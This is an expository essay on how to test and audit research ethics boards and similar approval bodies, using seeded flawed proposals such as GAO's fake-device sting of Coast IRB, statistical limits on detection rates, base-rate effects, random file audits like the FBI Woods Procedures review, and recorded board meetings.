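Two panels can agree perfectly because they approve everything. They can also agree because they miss the same flaws, or because both dislike an unfamiliar method and refuse a sound proposal that uses it. The formula above counts this shared bias as skill. High agreement is therefore a good sign only if the panels refuse or repair a fair number of proposals and the flaws they find are real. To learn what both panels miss, testers need proposals with known flaws, such as the invented study that GAO sent to three American boards.

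Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness either. The committees that refused the feeding trial gave reasons, and some that approved it had first raised the same objection. If there is a right answer about opt-out consent in that trial, either the three committees that refused it or the nine that approved it were wrong. But careful people can disagree about whether parents have really consented when nobody has asked them to sign anything.

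### Should committees agree at all?

Some people argue that consistency is the wrong aim for ethical judgement. Hard questions have no agreed answer, so committees that think for themselves will sometimes disagree, and pressure to agree could push members towards questions that a checklist can settle. Trace and Kolstoe, who have some sympathy with this view, object to the suggestion that committees should only apply agreed codes consistently, because new research keeps raising problems that no code anticipated. They expect some inconsistency in any process that relies on discussion, and say that nobody has yet worked out how much is acceptable.

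The reply works for the dispute over opt-out consent, but it covers only a small part of the inconsistency these studies found. In the herbal exercise, committees interpreted the word "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently. That is a question about what a statute means, and an applicant should get the same answer in Leeds as in Bristol. Most of the remarks about information sheets don't reflect deep moral disagreement either. The ratings of animal pain support this, since reviewers agreed when they had detailed criteria.

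Even when the question is hard, inconsistency lets researchers get past a committee's objections by applying to another, which the reply leaves out. Gale and colleagues advise researchers to do this if their application fails despite a careful defence, and the Health Research Authority's guidance allows it. If three in four committees would approve a trial, and each decides independently, a researcher willing to try twice would have a 94% chance of approval, so the stricter committees' objections would cause delay but protect hardly anyone.

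Committees can prevent this without thinking alike. The Authority has proposed a formal way to record and share past decisions on particular principles, and Gale and colleagues want committees to be able to search such a record. A committee could still refuse opt-out consent after others had accepted it, but it would have to explain how this trial differed or why the others were mistaken. The next committee to receive the application would see that explanation before voting.

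## Submit proposals with known flaws

The most direct test of a board is to submit seeded proposals, which contain deliberately planted flaws. The testers know the right decision before the board meets, whereas with real proposals someone has to work out afterwards which ones deserved refusal. Seeded proposals can also reveal when two panels that agree with each other have both overlooked the same danger.

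The test also takes up the board's time and usually means deceiving its members. Researchers and government investigators have run versions of it on American ethics committees. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed something similar for AI companies.

### How to run the test

The testers start from the board's written criteria. For an American ethics committee, these include minimising risks, keeping risks reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and obtaining informed consent. The wristband study without safety checks clearly fails the first criterion. A study on a subject that some members find distasteful may meet every criterion, so it would be a bad example of a flawed proposal.

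The flaws should violate several of the criteria. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) cites a 1984 report that boards are fairly good at protecting privacy and overseeing consent but worse at weighing risks against benefits. A test that used only faulty consent forms could make such a board look better than it is.

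People from different backgrounds outside the board should then grade how serious each flaw is. In a survey that Rosnow and colleagues describe, Kimmel asked psychologists to judge the ethical costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who put more weight on the costs were mostly women, had recent doctorates in fields such as counselling, and worked in service jobs. Those who put more weight on the benefits were mostly men who had held their doctorates longer and worked in research. The testers should keep a flawed proposal only if graders of both sorts agree that it should not go ahead as written, because the board could otherwise more easily dismiss the flaw as a matter of taste.

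The severity grades also help to interpret the results. A board that reads its proposals should catch nearly all of the most serious flaws and fewer of the mild ones. If it catches the same share of both, its objections may have little to do with the flaws.

Each flawed proposal needs a sound version that is identical except for the flaw. In the wristband study, for example, only the sound version might include weekly visits from a clinician. The testers choose at random which version each board receives. They never send a board both, because members would notice. Forscher (2019) explains the principle for a test of bias in grant reviews at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. To show that an applicant's apparent race or gender influences reviewers, an experimenter has to vary it at random and keep everything else the same. That experiment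 used 48 real grant proposals, half of which had won funding. Real proposals would be a good starting point for testing boards too, because they have the length and unresolved details that members are used to.

A refusal or repair counts as a detection only if it concerns the planted flaw. The supposedly sound version may also have a real problem, so the graders should recheck it when a board objects. If the board is right, the objection isn't a false alarm.

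Finally, somebody has to stop any test case that the board approves before anyone acts on it. A senior official outside the board, such as a hospital's chief executive, can keep a sealed list of the test cases and cancel any approvals. This is especially important with search warrants, which police could carry out within hours. The list also prevents a researcher with a dangerous plan from claiming afterwards that it was only a test.

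### Three flawed protocols at 22 universities

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

A substantial number of the boards approved the flawed designs, according to the National Academies' summary, which gives no count. A board might have accepted a design but still sent the protocol back for other reasons. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies.

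The objections to the consent forms are weaker evidence of careful reading than they seem. American boards in the 1970s changed consent forms more than anything else, so a board might well have objected to a complete form too. Goldman and Katz could have tested this by also sending sound versions, but they sent none.

The boards also recorded their judgements for the researchers, so they presumably knew they were in a study. They may have read more carefully than usual because someone was watching, or less carefully because no patient's safety depended on their decisions.

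Goldman and Katz wanted more regulation to make boards consistent and thought boards should examine scientific design. The chair of one of the boards in their study disagreed on both points. A decade later, Rosnow and colleagues, who sat on a research standards committee of the American Psychological Association, reported that the committee's members still disagreed about whether boards should review design.

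The chair has a good point about designs that are merely second-rate. But a trial that can't answer its question exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge, and the federal criteria require boards to weigh the risk against the knowledge. Testers can avoid most of this dispute by agreeing with the board in advance which design flaws its criteria cover, using examples that won't appear in the test.

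### Are boards reacting to risk or to politics?

A board might reject the flawed version of a proposal for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) examined one such reason by varying both a study's ethical risk and the political sensitivity of its subject.

An invented example shows why they needed to vary both. Suppose that many boards each receive one of four versions of a proposal, and refuse them at these rates:

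| | Uncontroversial subject | Politically sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically sound | 10% | 40% |
| Seriously flawed | 50% | 80% |

The gap between the sound, uncontroversial version and the flawed, sensitive one is 70 percentage points, of which the flaw accounts for 40 and the subject for 30. Testers who compared only these two versions might conclude that the boards were excellent at spotting flaws. They need all four versions to separate the effect of the flaw from that of the subject.

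Ceci and colleagues found tentative evidence that boards were more likely to block politically sensitive research than similar research on less controversial subjects, according to the Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*. They argued that some boards worried about the research's possible political or social implications as well as about the participants. Rosnow and colleagues, including Ceci, add that one university often approved a proposal unchanged when another in the same city amended or refused the same one.

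If this is right, a board can refuse a fair number of proposals, give serious-sounding reasons and still fail to apply its own criteria. But a sensitive subject can carry risks for participants. People who answer questions about illegal drug use, for example, could get into trouble if their names leaked, so the testers would need to make sure the sensitive version was no more dangerous than the other.

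*The psychology of psychology* (2015), a commentary on political bias in research, suggests reducing this problem by describing the same work in terms that appeal to opposite political values and checking whether board members change their decisions. Participants would face the same risks in both versions.

### A device that did not exist

In a bolder test, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical-device company and a product to help women heal after surgery (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*, testimony to Congress). The product matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators deliberately made parts of the protocol vague and gave the lead researcher a forged medical licence and a false career history.

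The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, chosen partly because they required less paperwork at the start. One was Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Its full board asked the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. They did so using medical information from the internet, and the board then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe".

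The other two boards asked much harder questions. One wanted the results of the animal tests the protocol mentioned, and its manager worried that the device could cause sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. A member of that board said it had voted unanimously to reject the protocol, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

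Coast never saw the animal results. It relied on the applicants' false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale as equivalent to an existing product. According to Kutz, the minutes show that the board accepted the claim as evidence that the device needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

American Medical News (2009) reported that Kutz called the approval "pretty much a rubber stamp". The description fits this decision, since the only notable change was to the wording of the consent form. It is harder to tell whether it fits the board, because even a good board sometimes misses a flaw. Suppose careful boards catch 90% of flaws like this one and careless boards catch 30%. A careless board is then seven times as likely to miss one. Someone who had put the chance that Coast was careless at 10% would now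 raise it to about 44%.

The FDA later sent Coast a warning letter that listed five "serious violations", according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. The agency was responding to the investigation, but its findings didn't depend only on one proposal that the board might have misjudged by bad luck.

The three boards may not have judged the same proposal, which weakens the comparison between them. Kutz's testimony mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with Coast, and without that claim the proposal would have looked riskier to the other two boards. The investigators also withdrew from both of those boards after the first round because they lacked the expertise to answer the questions, so a dishonest applicant with medical training might have got further.

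#### One bad apple?

In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, two people in the industry drew different lessons from the result. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another independent board, said it showed "one bad apple" in a system that was working. His company was taking over some of Coast's studies. Marjorie Speers, who directed an organisation that accredits boards, thought some university and hospital boards could have made the same mistake. She noted that the protocol was short and had no plan for monitoring participants' safety, but said many boards were unsure what such a plan should contain.

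The test can't settle this disagreement. Even if the three boards had been a random sample, two catching the flaw would give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the share of all boards that would catch it. They weren't, because the investigators had looked for boards with light paperwork. Speers had better grounds for her view because her organisation had examined hundreds of applications from boards, but she also had an interest in promoting accreditation.

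The investigators exposed a different weakness by setting up a fake review board. Its address was a mailbox, and its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

The federal health department had also registered the fake board and accepted the fake device company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research. The department had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 such promises a month, and it didn't check whether the information was true. So the company could have obtained approval from its own fake board even if every real board had refused the device. Representatives of one board that rejected the device said the official number on the company's website had made the company seem credible.

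### How many flawed proposals are enough?

Coast missed the only test case it received. A board that catches 95% of flaws would miss one in twenty, so a single miss is consistent with a very wide range of detection rates.

A single success says just as little. If a board catches all of n flawed proposals, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its detection rate is:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

For five proposals, the limit is 55%. A board that catches 55% of flaws has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row (0.55^5), and a worse board has a smaller chance. The next table also shows how much one miss lowers the limit.

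| Flawed proposals submitted | Lower limit if the board catches all of them | Lower limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |

To support a claim that a board catches at least 90% of flaws, the testers would need to submit 29 flawed proposals and have the board catch the flaw in every one. To support a claim of at least 95%, they would need 59 proposals, again with no misses. Few boards could review that many test proposals without noticing the test.

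The limits apply only to flaws like the ones in the test. If all 20 proposals lacked a safety plan, a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the board notices a dangerous dose. Submitting a mixture of flaws gives a better picture of the board's work but leaves only a few cases of each type. If a board is excellent on consent and hopeless on dosing, the testers might see signs of this without having enough cases to prove it.

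Testers can collect cases faster by sending one proposal to each of 20 boards, but this measures only the boards' average performance. An average of 80% could mean that every board catches four flaws in five, or that 16 boards catch every flaw and four catch none. The difference matters because participants in a study have only one board to protect them.

### Why some of the proposals must be sound

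In 2015, British committees returned 71% of applications after full meetings. A committee that returned applications at random at that rate would have an 18% chance of returning all five flawed proposals in a test. If it did, and the testers counted every return as a success, its detection rate would appear to be at least 55%.

The committee's letters help show whether it noticed the flaw. If it complains only about spelling, it has not caught the missing safety plan. But a committee might ask every applicant to "describe the arrangements for patient safety", and the psychiatrist might respond by adding the weekly visits, which would fix a flaw the committee may never have noticed. If the committee sent the same request about the version that already included the visits, the testers would know that the request was routine.

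When a test includes sound proposals as controls, it takes far fewer cases to show that a board pays attention to merit than to show that it is reliable. Suppose a board receives five flawed proposals and five sound ones, and acts on exactly the five flawed ones. If it had picked five of the ten at random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. Ten proposals are therefore enough to make rubber-stamping a very poor explanation, but they can't show that the board catches more than 55% of flaws.

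Most results will be less clear-cut. A board might catch 16 of 20 flawed proposals and wrongly object to 4 of 20 sound ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 77 points. The board clearly distinguishes flawed proposals from sound ones, but how well it does so is uncertain.

Sound proposals, submitted as controls, also show whether a strict board is blocking good research. A board that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only flawed proposals. *Do IRBs Pass the Minimal Harm Test?* describes boards that delayed or blocked research that could not plausibly have posed more than minimal risk. Rosnow and colleagues argue that failing to carry out a proposed study has ethical consequences, just as carrying it out does.

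Unjustified objections are a bigger problem in ordinary work than they appear in the test. In the last example, 16 of the board's 20 objections (80%) were justified. But if only 5% of its real proposals are flawed, then out of 1,000 proposals it would object to 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 17% of its objections would be justified. That could still be worth it if the flaws were deadly and the delays to sound studies short.

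### What happens when flaws are rare

A test in which half the proposals are flawed may also change how members behave. In visual-search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If ethics committees react the same way, the test will overstate the share of flaws they catch in ordinary work.

One possible reason is that people stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that the same warning sign is weaker evidence of a flaw when flaws are rare. Suppose an unexplained gap in the safety section appears in 60% of seriously flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones. If half of all proposals are seriously flawed, a proposal with such a gap has an 86% chance of being flawed. If only 2% are, the chance is 11%, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible would approve the proposal.

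That would be a poor rule for protecting patients. Even with an 11% chance of a flaw, the reviewer should stop the proposal if missing a flaw is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly questioning a sound study. Missing a danger to patients would often be at least that bad, since a wrongly questioned researcher may only have to write a letter.

Levari and colleagues (2018) had people judge research proposals and found that as unethical proposals became rare, people began to call proposals unethical that they would previously have accepted. This looks like the opposite of what happened in the visual searches, where rarity made people less willing to report a target.

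The two findings probably don't conflict, because the tasks are different. Someone searching suitcases for guns has to find them, but what counts as a gun doesn't depend on how many the searcher has seen that day. A reader judging a proposal may have all the facts and still have to decide what counts as unethical. If readers compare each proposal with others they have seen recently, a mildly worrying one will stand out more when the really bad ones are gone.

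Review board members must find a dangerous dose on page 40 of a protocol, and they must also decide whether a small payment puts unfair pressure on participants. As serious flaws become rarer, a board could miss more hidden dangers and also object to more harmless payments.

Its records might not show any change. Here is an invented board that receives 1,000 proposals in each of two years:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
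|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed proposals | 100 | 20 |
| Flawed proposals caught | 80 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Sound proposals wrongly acted on | 45 (5%) | 113 (11.5%) |
| Share of all proposals acted on | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The board's detection rate and false-alarm rate have both become worse because flawed proposals are rarer, yet it acts on the same share of proposals. Someone who compared only the base rates and the shares acted on would miss these changes and wrongly conclude that the board ignored the proposals' merits.

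It is unclear how strongly either effect applies to real boards. The visual-search studies used images, and the people in the experiment by Levari and colleagues were not running a real committee. Written criteria might keep a board's standard from drifting, and a second reader might find a danger the first missed.

Testers could answer the question by sending two groups of similar boards the same test proposals, some with hidden flaws and some borderline. For several months beforehand, one in every ten proposals the first group received would be flawed, compared with one in every fifty for the second group. If both effects are real, the second group should miss more of the hidden flaws and object to more of the borderline cases.

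A routine test works best when flaws stay about as rare as usual. A board that reviews 300 proposals a year might receive ten test cases, five of them flawed. That would add only about 3% to its workload, but collecting 20 flawed cases would take four years. Submitting flawed proposals more often would give an answer sooner, but the members may then notice something unusual or change how they read.

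### Objections to covert testing

Coast complained that the government had committed fraud against a company with no record of wrongdoing. In a press release published by Applied Clinical Trials, Coast accused the investigators of mail and wire fraud and of breaking Virginia law by forging a medical licence. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the company had spent over $100,000 defending itself and had laid off at least five people. He thought the committee should have called a conference of industry leaders to decide what needed fixing.

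The forged licence does little to excuse the approval. None of the three boards noticed that the licence or the company was fake, but two still objected because the protocol lacked evidence that the device was safe. A board could see that the animal results were missing without discovering the fraud, though Khin-Maung-Gyi was right that discovering such an elaborate fraud would have been a lot to expect.

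Coast had a better case about the false claim of FDA clearance. If the claim had been true, the device would have been much less worrying, so the lie made the proposal look safer than it was. The approval may show mainly that Coast trusted what applicants told it. That is a serious weakness, but a board with that weakness might still recognise a dangerous study if it were described honestly.

Testers can avoid most of the forgery by planting the flaw in the proposal's text and using a real researcher willing to act as the applicant. The psychiatrist could submit the wristband study under her own name and qualifications. She would still deceive the board about her intentions, but every document it needed to judge the study would be accurate. Testers who also want to know whether a board checks licences should test that separately, with the licensing authority's permission.

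Members can agree to some deception in advance, as the British committees in the feeding-trial test did. But most of the committees asked had declined, and those that most need testing may be the least likely to volunteer. A university that runs its own board could tell members when they join that it occasionally sends test cases, so that those who object can decline the job.

Test proposals also take up members' time. If ten members spend an hour on each one, 20 proposals will take 200 hours, and real applicants may have to wait longer. That time is easiest to justify for boards that review dangerous research or approve almost everything unchanged. For a board that handles only harmless questionnaires, checking its records would probably be enough.

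The consequences of failing may be much larger than the cost of the test. Coast closed within weeks of the hearing and, CenterWatch reports, had to transfer about 300 active trials to other boards. The participants in those trials had no part in the dispute. One missed case would be weak statistical grounds for closing a board, although the FDA had also found violations at Coast.

Testers could reduce the harm by giving the board its results privately and letting it correct its procedures first. But patients may keep joining badly reviewed studies while the board improves. The testers and the board should therefore agree beforehand which findings they would report to the regulator at once, such as the approval of a study that would probably kill someone.

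#### What if the board expects a test?

Boards may behave differently if they know that tests are coming, as some committees seem to have done in the British exercises. Members who expect a test in March, for example, may read proposals carefully only that month.

Expecting a test proposal at any time may usefully change how board members review. Members who can't tell test proposals from real ones have to read them all with the same care, which benefits participants in real studies. The measured detection rate would then describe how the board performs under regular testing. The rate might not stay the same after the tests stopped, and untested boards might not do equally well.

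This method is less reliable when people recognise the test cases, as four coordinators did with the feeding trial. Invented applicants could be easier to spot, because nobody in the department has heard of them. Members might also become suspicious of every unfamiliar name and treat honest newcomers more harshly. Testers could detect this by separately tracking the false-alarm rate for newcomers' sound proposals.

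After a round of tests, the testers can ask board members which proposals they suspect were fake. If members do no better than chance, the results are unlikely to be explained by members recognising the fakes. A stronger check is to have outside readers look for serious flaws in real applications the board has reviewed. If the board caught only 40% of those flaws but 90% of equally serious flaws in the test proposals, its members have probably learned to recognise the tests.

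## Examine approved proposals and the deliberation behind them

Seeded proposals require deception, but testers can learn a lot without it by reviewing real proposals that a board has approved. They can check a sample of the files against the original evidence to see whether the approvals were justified. They can also study meetings, minutes and interviews to see how members reach their decisions.

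### Why not start with the cases that went wrong?

Inspectors often examine a board's files because of allegations or earlier problems. According to GAO, these prompted 59 of the 88 inspections that the US Office for Human Research Protections completed from 2010 to 2021. Such inspections may help the people affected, but they are a poor basis for judging how well a board usually works.

One of them concerned a trial of oxygen treatment for premature babies at 22 American sites. The researchers compared a lower and a higher level of oxygen, both within professional guidelines, to see which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. The lower-oxygen group had fewer cases of the disease but significantly more deaths. In 2013 the Office found that the ethics committee at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out "reasonably foreseeable risks", including the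 possibly higher risk of death with less oxygen.

Knowing that a death happened makes it hard to judge how foreseeable it was. The Office put its action against the university on hold until it could write guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and was still finalising that guidance in January 2023. Auditors can reduce the effect of hindsight by reading files without knowing how the studies turned out.

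Inspectors who examine only the studies that went wrong also have nothing to compare them with. Suppose they look at ten studies in which someone was injured and find vague safety plans in six. If 60% of the studies without injuries also had vague plans, the vagueness may have had nothing to do with the injuries. The board would also have a much wider problem than the ten cases suggested, because it had approved vague plans in most of its studies.

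#### Counting harms takes too long

Comparing how many people are hurt in the studies that different boards approve usually won't work, because serious harm is too rare. Suppose one in 1,000 studies approved by a careful board seriously harms someone, compared with two in 1,000 for a careless board. If each approves 300 studies a year, the careful board has a 74% chance of a year without serious harm, and the careless board has a 55% chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each board would have to approve about 23,500 studies, which would take 78 years.

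Counts of common harms have a different problem because they depend on the kind of research a board reviews. Federal officials once considered making researchers report all adverse events to a central database, and GAO reports that some officials thought the database could be used to compare boards. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a study, whether or not the study caused it, so a board that reviews cancer trials would have a worse record than one that reviews sleep questionnaires, however well it did its job. The officials dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would support general conclusions.

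Looking at harms also misses the sound studies that a board refused. If a board approves a dangerous study, someone may get hurt and complain, but a refused study usually doesn't happen, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe or what patients would have gained from it. If the board keeps refused proposals, auditors can include some in their sample and judge them by the same criteria.

### Draw the sample from every approval

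In a fresh audit, an auditor from outside the board picks approved files at random and compares them with the original evidence. For the wristband study, that might mean reading the patients' treatment guidelines and earlier research on relapse as well as the psychiatrist's summary of them. The board shouldn't know in advance which files the auditor will choose, because applicants and staff could tidy them up beforehand.

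A board can miss most of the seriously flawed proposals it receives even when few of its approvals are seriously flawed. Suppose a board approves 900 proposals unchanged and refuses or repairs another 100. Auditors read 180 of the unchanged approvals and find that 9, or 5%, were seriously flawed, which suggests about 45 among the 900. If they also find that 30 of the other 100 proposals were seriously flawed, then the board caught 30 of about 75, or 40%.

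The estimate is rough. With 9 failures in 180 files, the true number of flawed approvals could easily be between about 21 and 84, which would put the detection rate between 26% and 59%.

### Twenty-nine surveillance applications

In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Inspector General (internal watchdog) of the US Justice Department, reported serious errors in all four applications the FBI had made to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to monitor one American, Carter Page. Because all four concerned the same man, they could not show whether the FBI had treated Page unusually badly or made similar mistakes with everyone.

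To find out, Horowitz's staff visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 other applications the court had approved. The FBI requires its agents to keep a document supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must sign a form confirming the documents are there. The FBI introduced these rules, known as the Woods Procedures, in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications.

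The auditors compared each application with its supporting file. Horowitz (2020) reported in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* that the FBI could not find four of the files, and in three of those cases did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and around 65 in one.

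The Page applications had fewer violations of the Woods Procedures, on average, than the 29 in the wider audit, according to the commentary site emptywheel (2020). That makes it harder to argue that agents were careless about documents only in the Page case. But the auditors did not look for facts that agents had left out of the 29 applications, so they could not show whether omissions like those in the Page case were common.

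The auditors also chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that a later inventory found files missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications, or 2.6%. In the sample, files were missing for 4 of 29, or 14%. If the true rate were 2.6%, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such cases only about once in 150 attempts. The inventory covered a wider group of applications and may have missed some gaps, but it would be unwise to assume that the 29 were typical.

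#### Reviews that nobody put together

The FBI and the Justice Department already did their own accuracy reviews after the court had approved an application. Horowitz looked at 34 reports from these reviews at the same eight offices, covering 42 applications. The reports listed about 390 problems, and only three applications had none.

These reviews were easier to pass than Horowitz's audit because the field offices knew beforehand which application the reviewers would check and could gather documents from anywhere to support it. Even so, the reviewers found about nine problems per application. FBI headquarters checked that its own lawyers' reports had arrived but did not combine the results to see whether the Woods Procedures worked. Anyone auditing a board should therefore ask for its past quality checks before starting new ones.

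Errors also carried over into renewals. The FBI normally has to renew surveillance of an American every 90 days and recheck the old facts each time, but some agents told the auditors they checked only the new ones. In one case, mistakes in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

#### How many of the errors mattered?

Horowitz's staff had checked only whether the right documents were in the right file. They did not decide which errors were important. The court ordered the government to decide that, and the FBI's lawyers searched elsewhere for supporting documents, which they found in many cases.

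By July 2020 the government had counted 203 errors or unsupported facts in the 29 applications and judged two of them material, according to the Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020). By October the total was 209, four of them material. The other errors affected 27 of the 29 applications. The Inspector General's staff later counted another 209 cases in which the required document had been missing from the file but the FBI had found support elsewhere.

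"Material" here means capable of influencing the court's decision on whether there was probable cause. The examples in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's final report show how much depends on that judgement:

| What the application stated | What the evidence showed | Government's view |
|---|---|---|
| The target expressed support for an organisation | The target had made the remarks to provoke the police | Material |
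| The target supported a particular group | The target supported a particular cause | Material |
| The target was returning from the country of concern | The target was returning from a country on another continent | Not material |
| The target quoted a religious passage in a post | The post gave only the reference to the passage | Not material |

The third error seems surprising because a trip to a country whose spies worry the FBI could make someone look more suspicious. The application may have contained so much other evidence that the trip made no difference, but readers of the public report can't check whether it did.

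The department concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined probable cause. A writer for Lawfare likewise described them as mostly technical mistakes that had not affected any of the court's decisions. There is good evidence that they were mostly technical. Many were wrong dates and typing mistakes. The 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual statements, according to an FBI lawyer's sworn statement reported by the Jacksonville Free Press, so about 3% had an error.

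The claim that no decision was affected is weaker, because it comes from the department itself. Lawyers in its Office of Intelligence help write the applications and represent the government before the court, and the same office decided which errors were material. The lawyers said they leaned towards disclosure, and they did report errors that Horowitz's staff had missed. But if they had found that an error affected a decision, they would have had to tell the court that their own office had obtained surveillance without good grounds. Outside lawyers with security clearance could have judged the corrected applications more independently.

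The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per statement or per application. Four material errors are about 0.06% of 6,700 statements, but they occurred in three of 29 applications, or about 10%. The rate per application is more relevant to a person under surveillance, because one false statement could change the decision in a close case.

#### Bad judgement or bad information?

The judges saw the application but not the supporting file, and relied on the government's assurance that the facts were right. The target of the surveillance was not there to correct any mistakes. A judge could therefore read the whole application, apply the law correctly and still approve surveillance because of a false statement, so the 209 errors should not be counted as 209 failures by the judges.

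Auditors can distinguish poor judgment from false information by having two people read each file. One sees exactly what the board saw, the other sees the corrected facts, and each decides whether the board should have approved the proposal. Suppose that, of 200 approvals, six should have failed on the information the board had, and another ten fail only after the auditors correct the facts. The board judged badly in 3% of cases and was working from false information in a further 5%. Training the members might prevent the six mistakes, but preventing the other ten would take better checks on what applicants tell the board.

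Horowitz's staff did not attempt the first reading, so their audit shows little about how well the judges decided. They found a weakness in the information the judges received.

That doesn't excuse a board that could easily have discovered the truth. Coast IRB could have searched a public database for the clearance its applicants had invented. The surveillance judges had no comparable database, but they could have asked for the documents behind a few statements. A board can learn that its information is unreliable without checking every fact. If 3% of statements were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, a judge who checked ten statements in one application would have about a 27% chance of finding an error. Checking ten statements in each of ten applications would raise the chance to about 96%.

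### Does anyone measure whether ethics boards work?

No American agency runs an audit like this of how well ethics boards protect people. GAO found in 2023 that the two federal overseers had never assessed the boards' effectiveness, a gap they already knew about. In 1998, the health department's inspector general had recommended work on performance measures. The department then paid the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to study the protection of research participants, but the reports contained no specific criteria for judging boards. In 2011, a presidential commission again asked for better methods.

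The agencies inspect boards for compliance with the rules. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections from 2010 to 2021 and found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of them. The Office for Human Research Protections found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. The FDA's 4% excludes boards with lesser faults that they could correct voluntarily, and the Office considers its inspections more thorough than the FDA's, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the Office visited much worse boards.

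The Office's figure for all inspections, including those prompted by complaints, was lower, at 42%, which implies about 37% for the complaint-driven ones alone. Some of those complaints concerned researchers rather than the board, which probably explains much of the difference. This difference is another reason not to judge boards only by the cases that cause trouble.

Compliance also doesn't show that a board makes good decisions. The most common faults in the FDA's formal letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, but a board could keep excellent minutes and still discuss proposals carelessly. The Office found some faults that bear more directly on decisions, such as boards approving research without enough information about its risks, but each year it inspects fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

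GAO listed several possible substitutes for a direct measure of protection. Experts had suggested having outsiders audit meetings, having boards review mock proposals, and surveying members, researchers and participants. None of these methods had been widely studied. GAO recommended that the agencies bring together people to choose some methods to try, and the health department agreed.

### What members talk about

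Few researchers have watched boards at work. Of the 198 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, only 12 used participant observation, in which a researcher sits in on the activity being studied.

For *How Closely Do Institutional Review Boards Follow the Common Rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading American medical centres. The Common Rule is the set of federal regulations that lists what ethics boards must consider. The researchers transcribed the discussions, noted which of the required criteria members discussed, and read the applications.

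The members talked a great deal about consent forms and asked for changes to them in 88% of 104 reviews, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. They addressed risk much less consistently. In studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address how to reduce it. Summaries of the research differ on whether 50% or 57% of reviews failed to compare the risks with the benefits.

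Silence in a meeting may be harmless. If the application explains the safety plan well and two members checked it the night before, the board has little reason to discuss it. Lidz thought staff could handle some criteria, such as privacy, with a careful checklist, leaving members more time for safety. He also praised the discussions he had heard as thoughtful and serious. *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* quotes him as saying that boards "just sometimes don't cover everything".

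This defence is reasonable for some of the gaps, but not all. Some applications excluded groups of people from a study without explaining why. Boards did not discuss the exclusion in 60% of those cases, although the rules require them to check that selection is fair. Members could not have learned the reason from the application. Staff might have settled the matter privately with the researcher, but this gap looks much more like an oversight than the others do.

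The results may also be better than usual, because these were leading medical centres and members may be more thorough when they know someone is recording them.

A board can discuss a proposal fully and still apply an incomplete standard. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a study by Wilkes and colleagues of the written procedures and guidance of 36 American boards. Nearly all mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are outside factors that can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. A member could follow such guidance faithfully without asking whether a trial can answer its question.

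#### Reading the minutes

Minutes take less work to review than recordings and cover more meetings. An ethics auditor may treat thin minutes as a warning. The hospital group Cambridge Health Alliance keeps a list of common faults, which includes minutes and conversations with members that indicate little substantive review at meetings. Thin minutes could also come from a secretary who writes little down. Auditors who suspect this can sit in on one meeting and compare their own notes with the official record.

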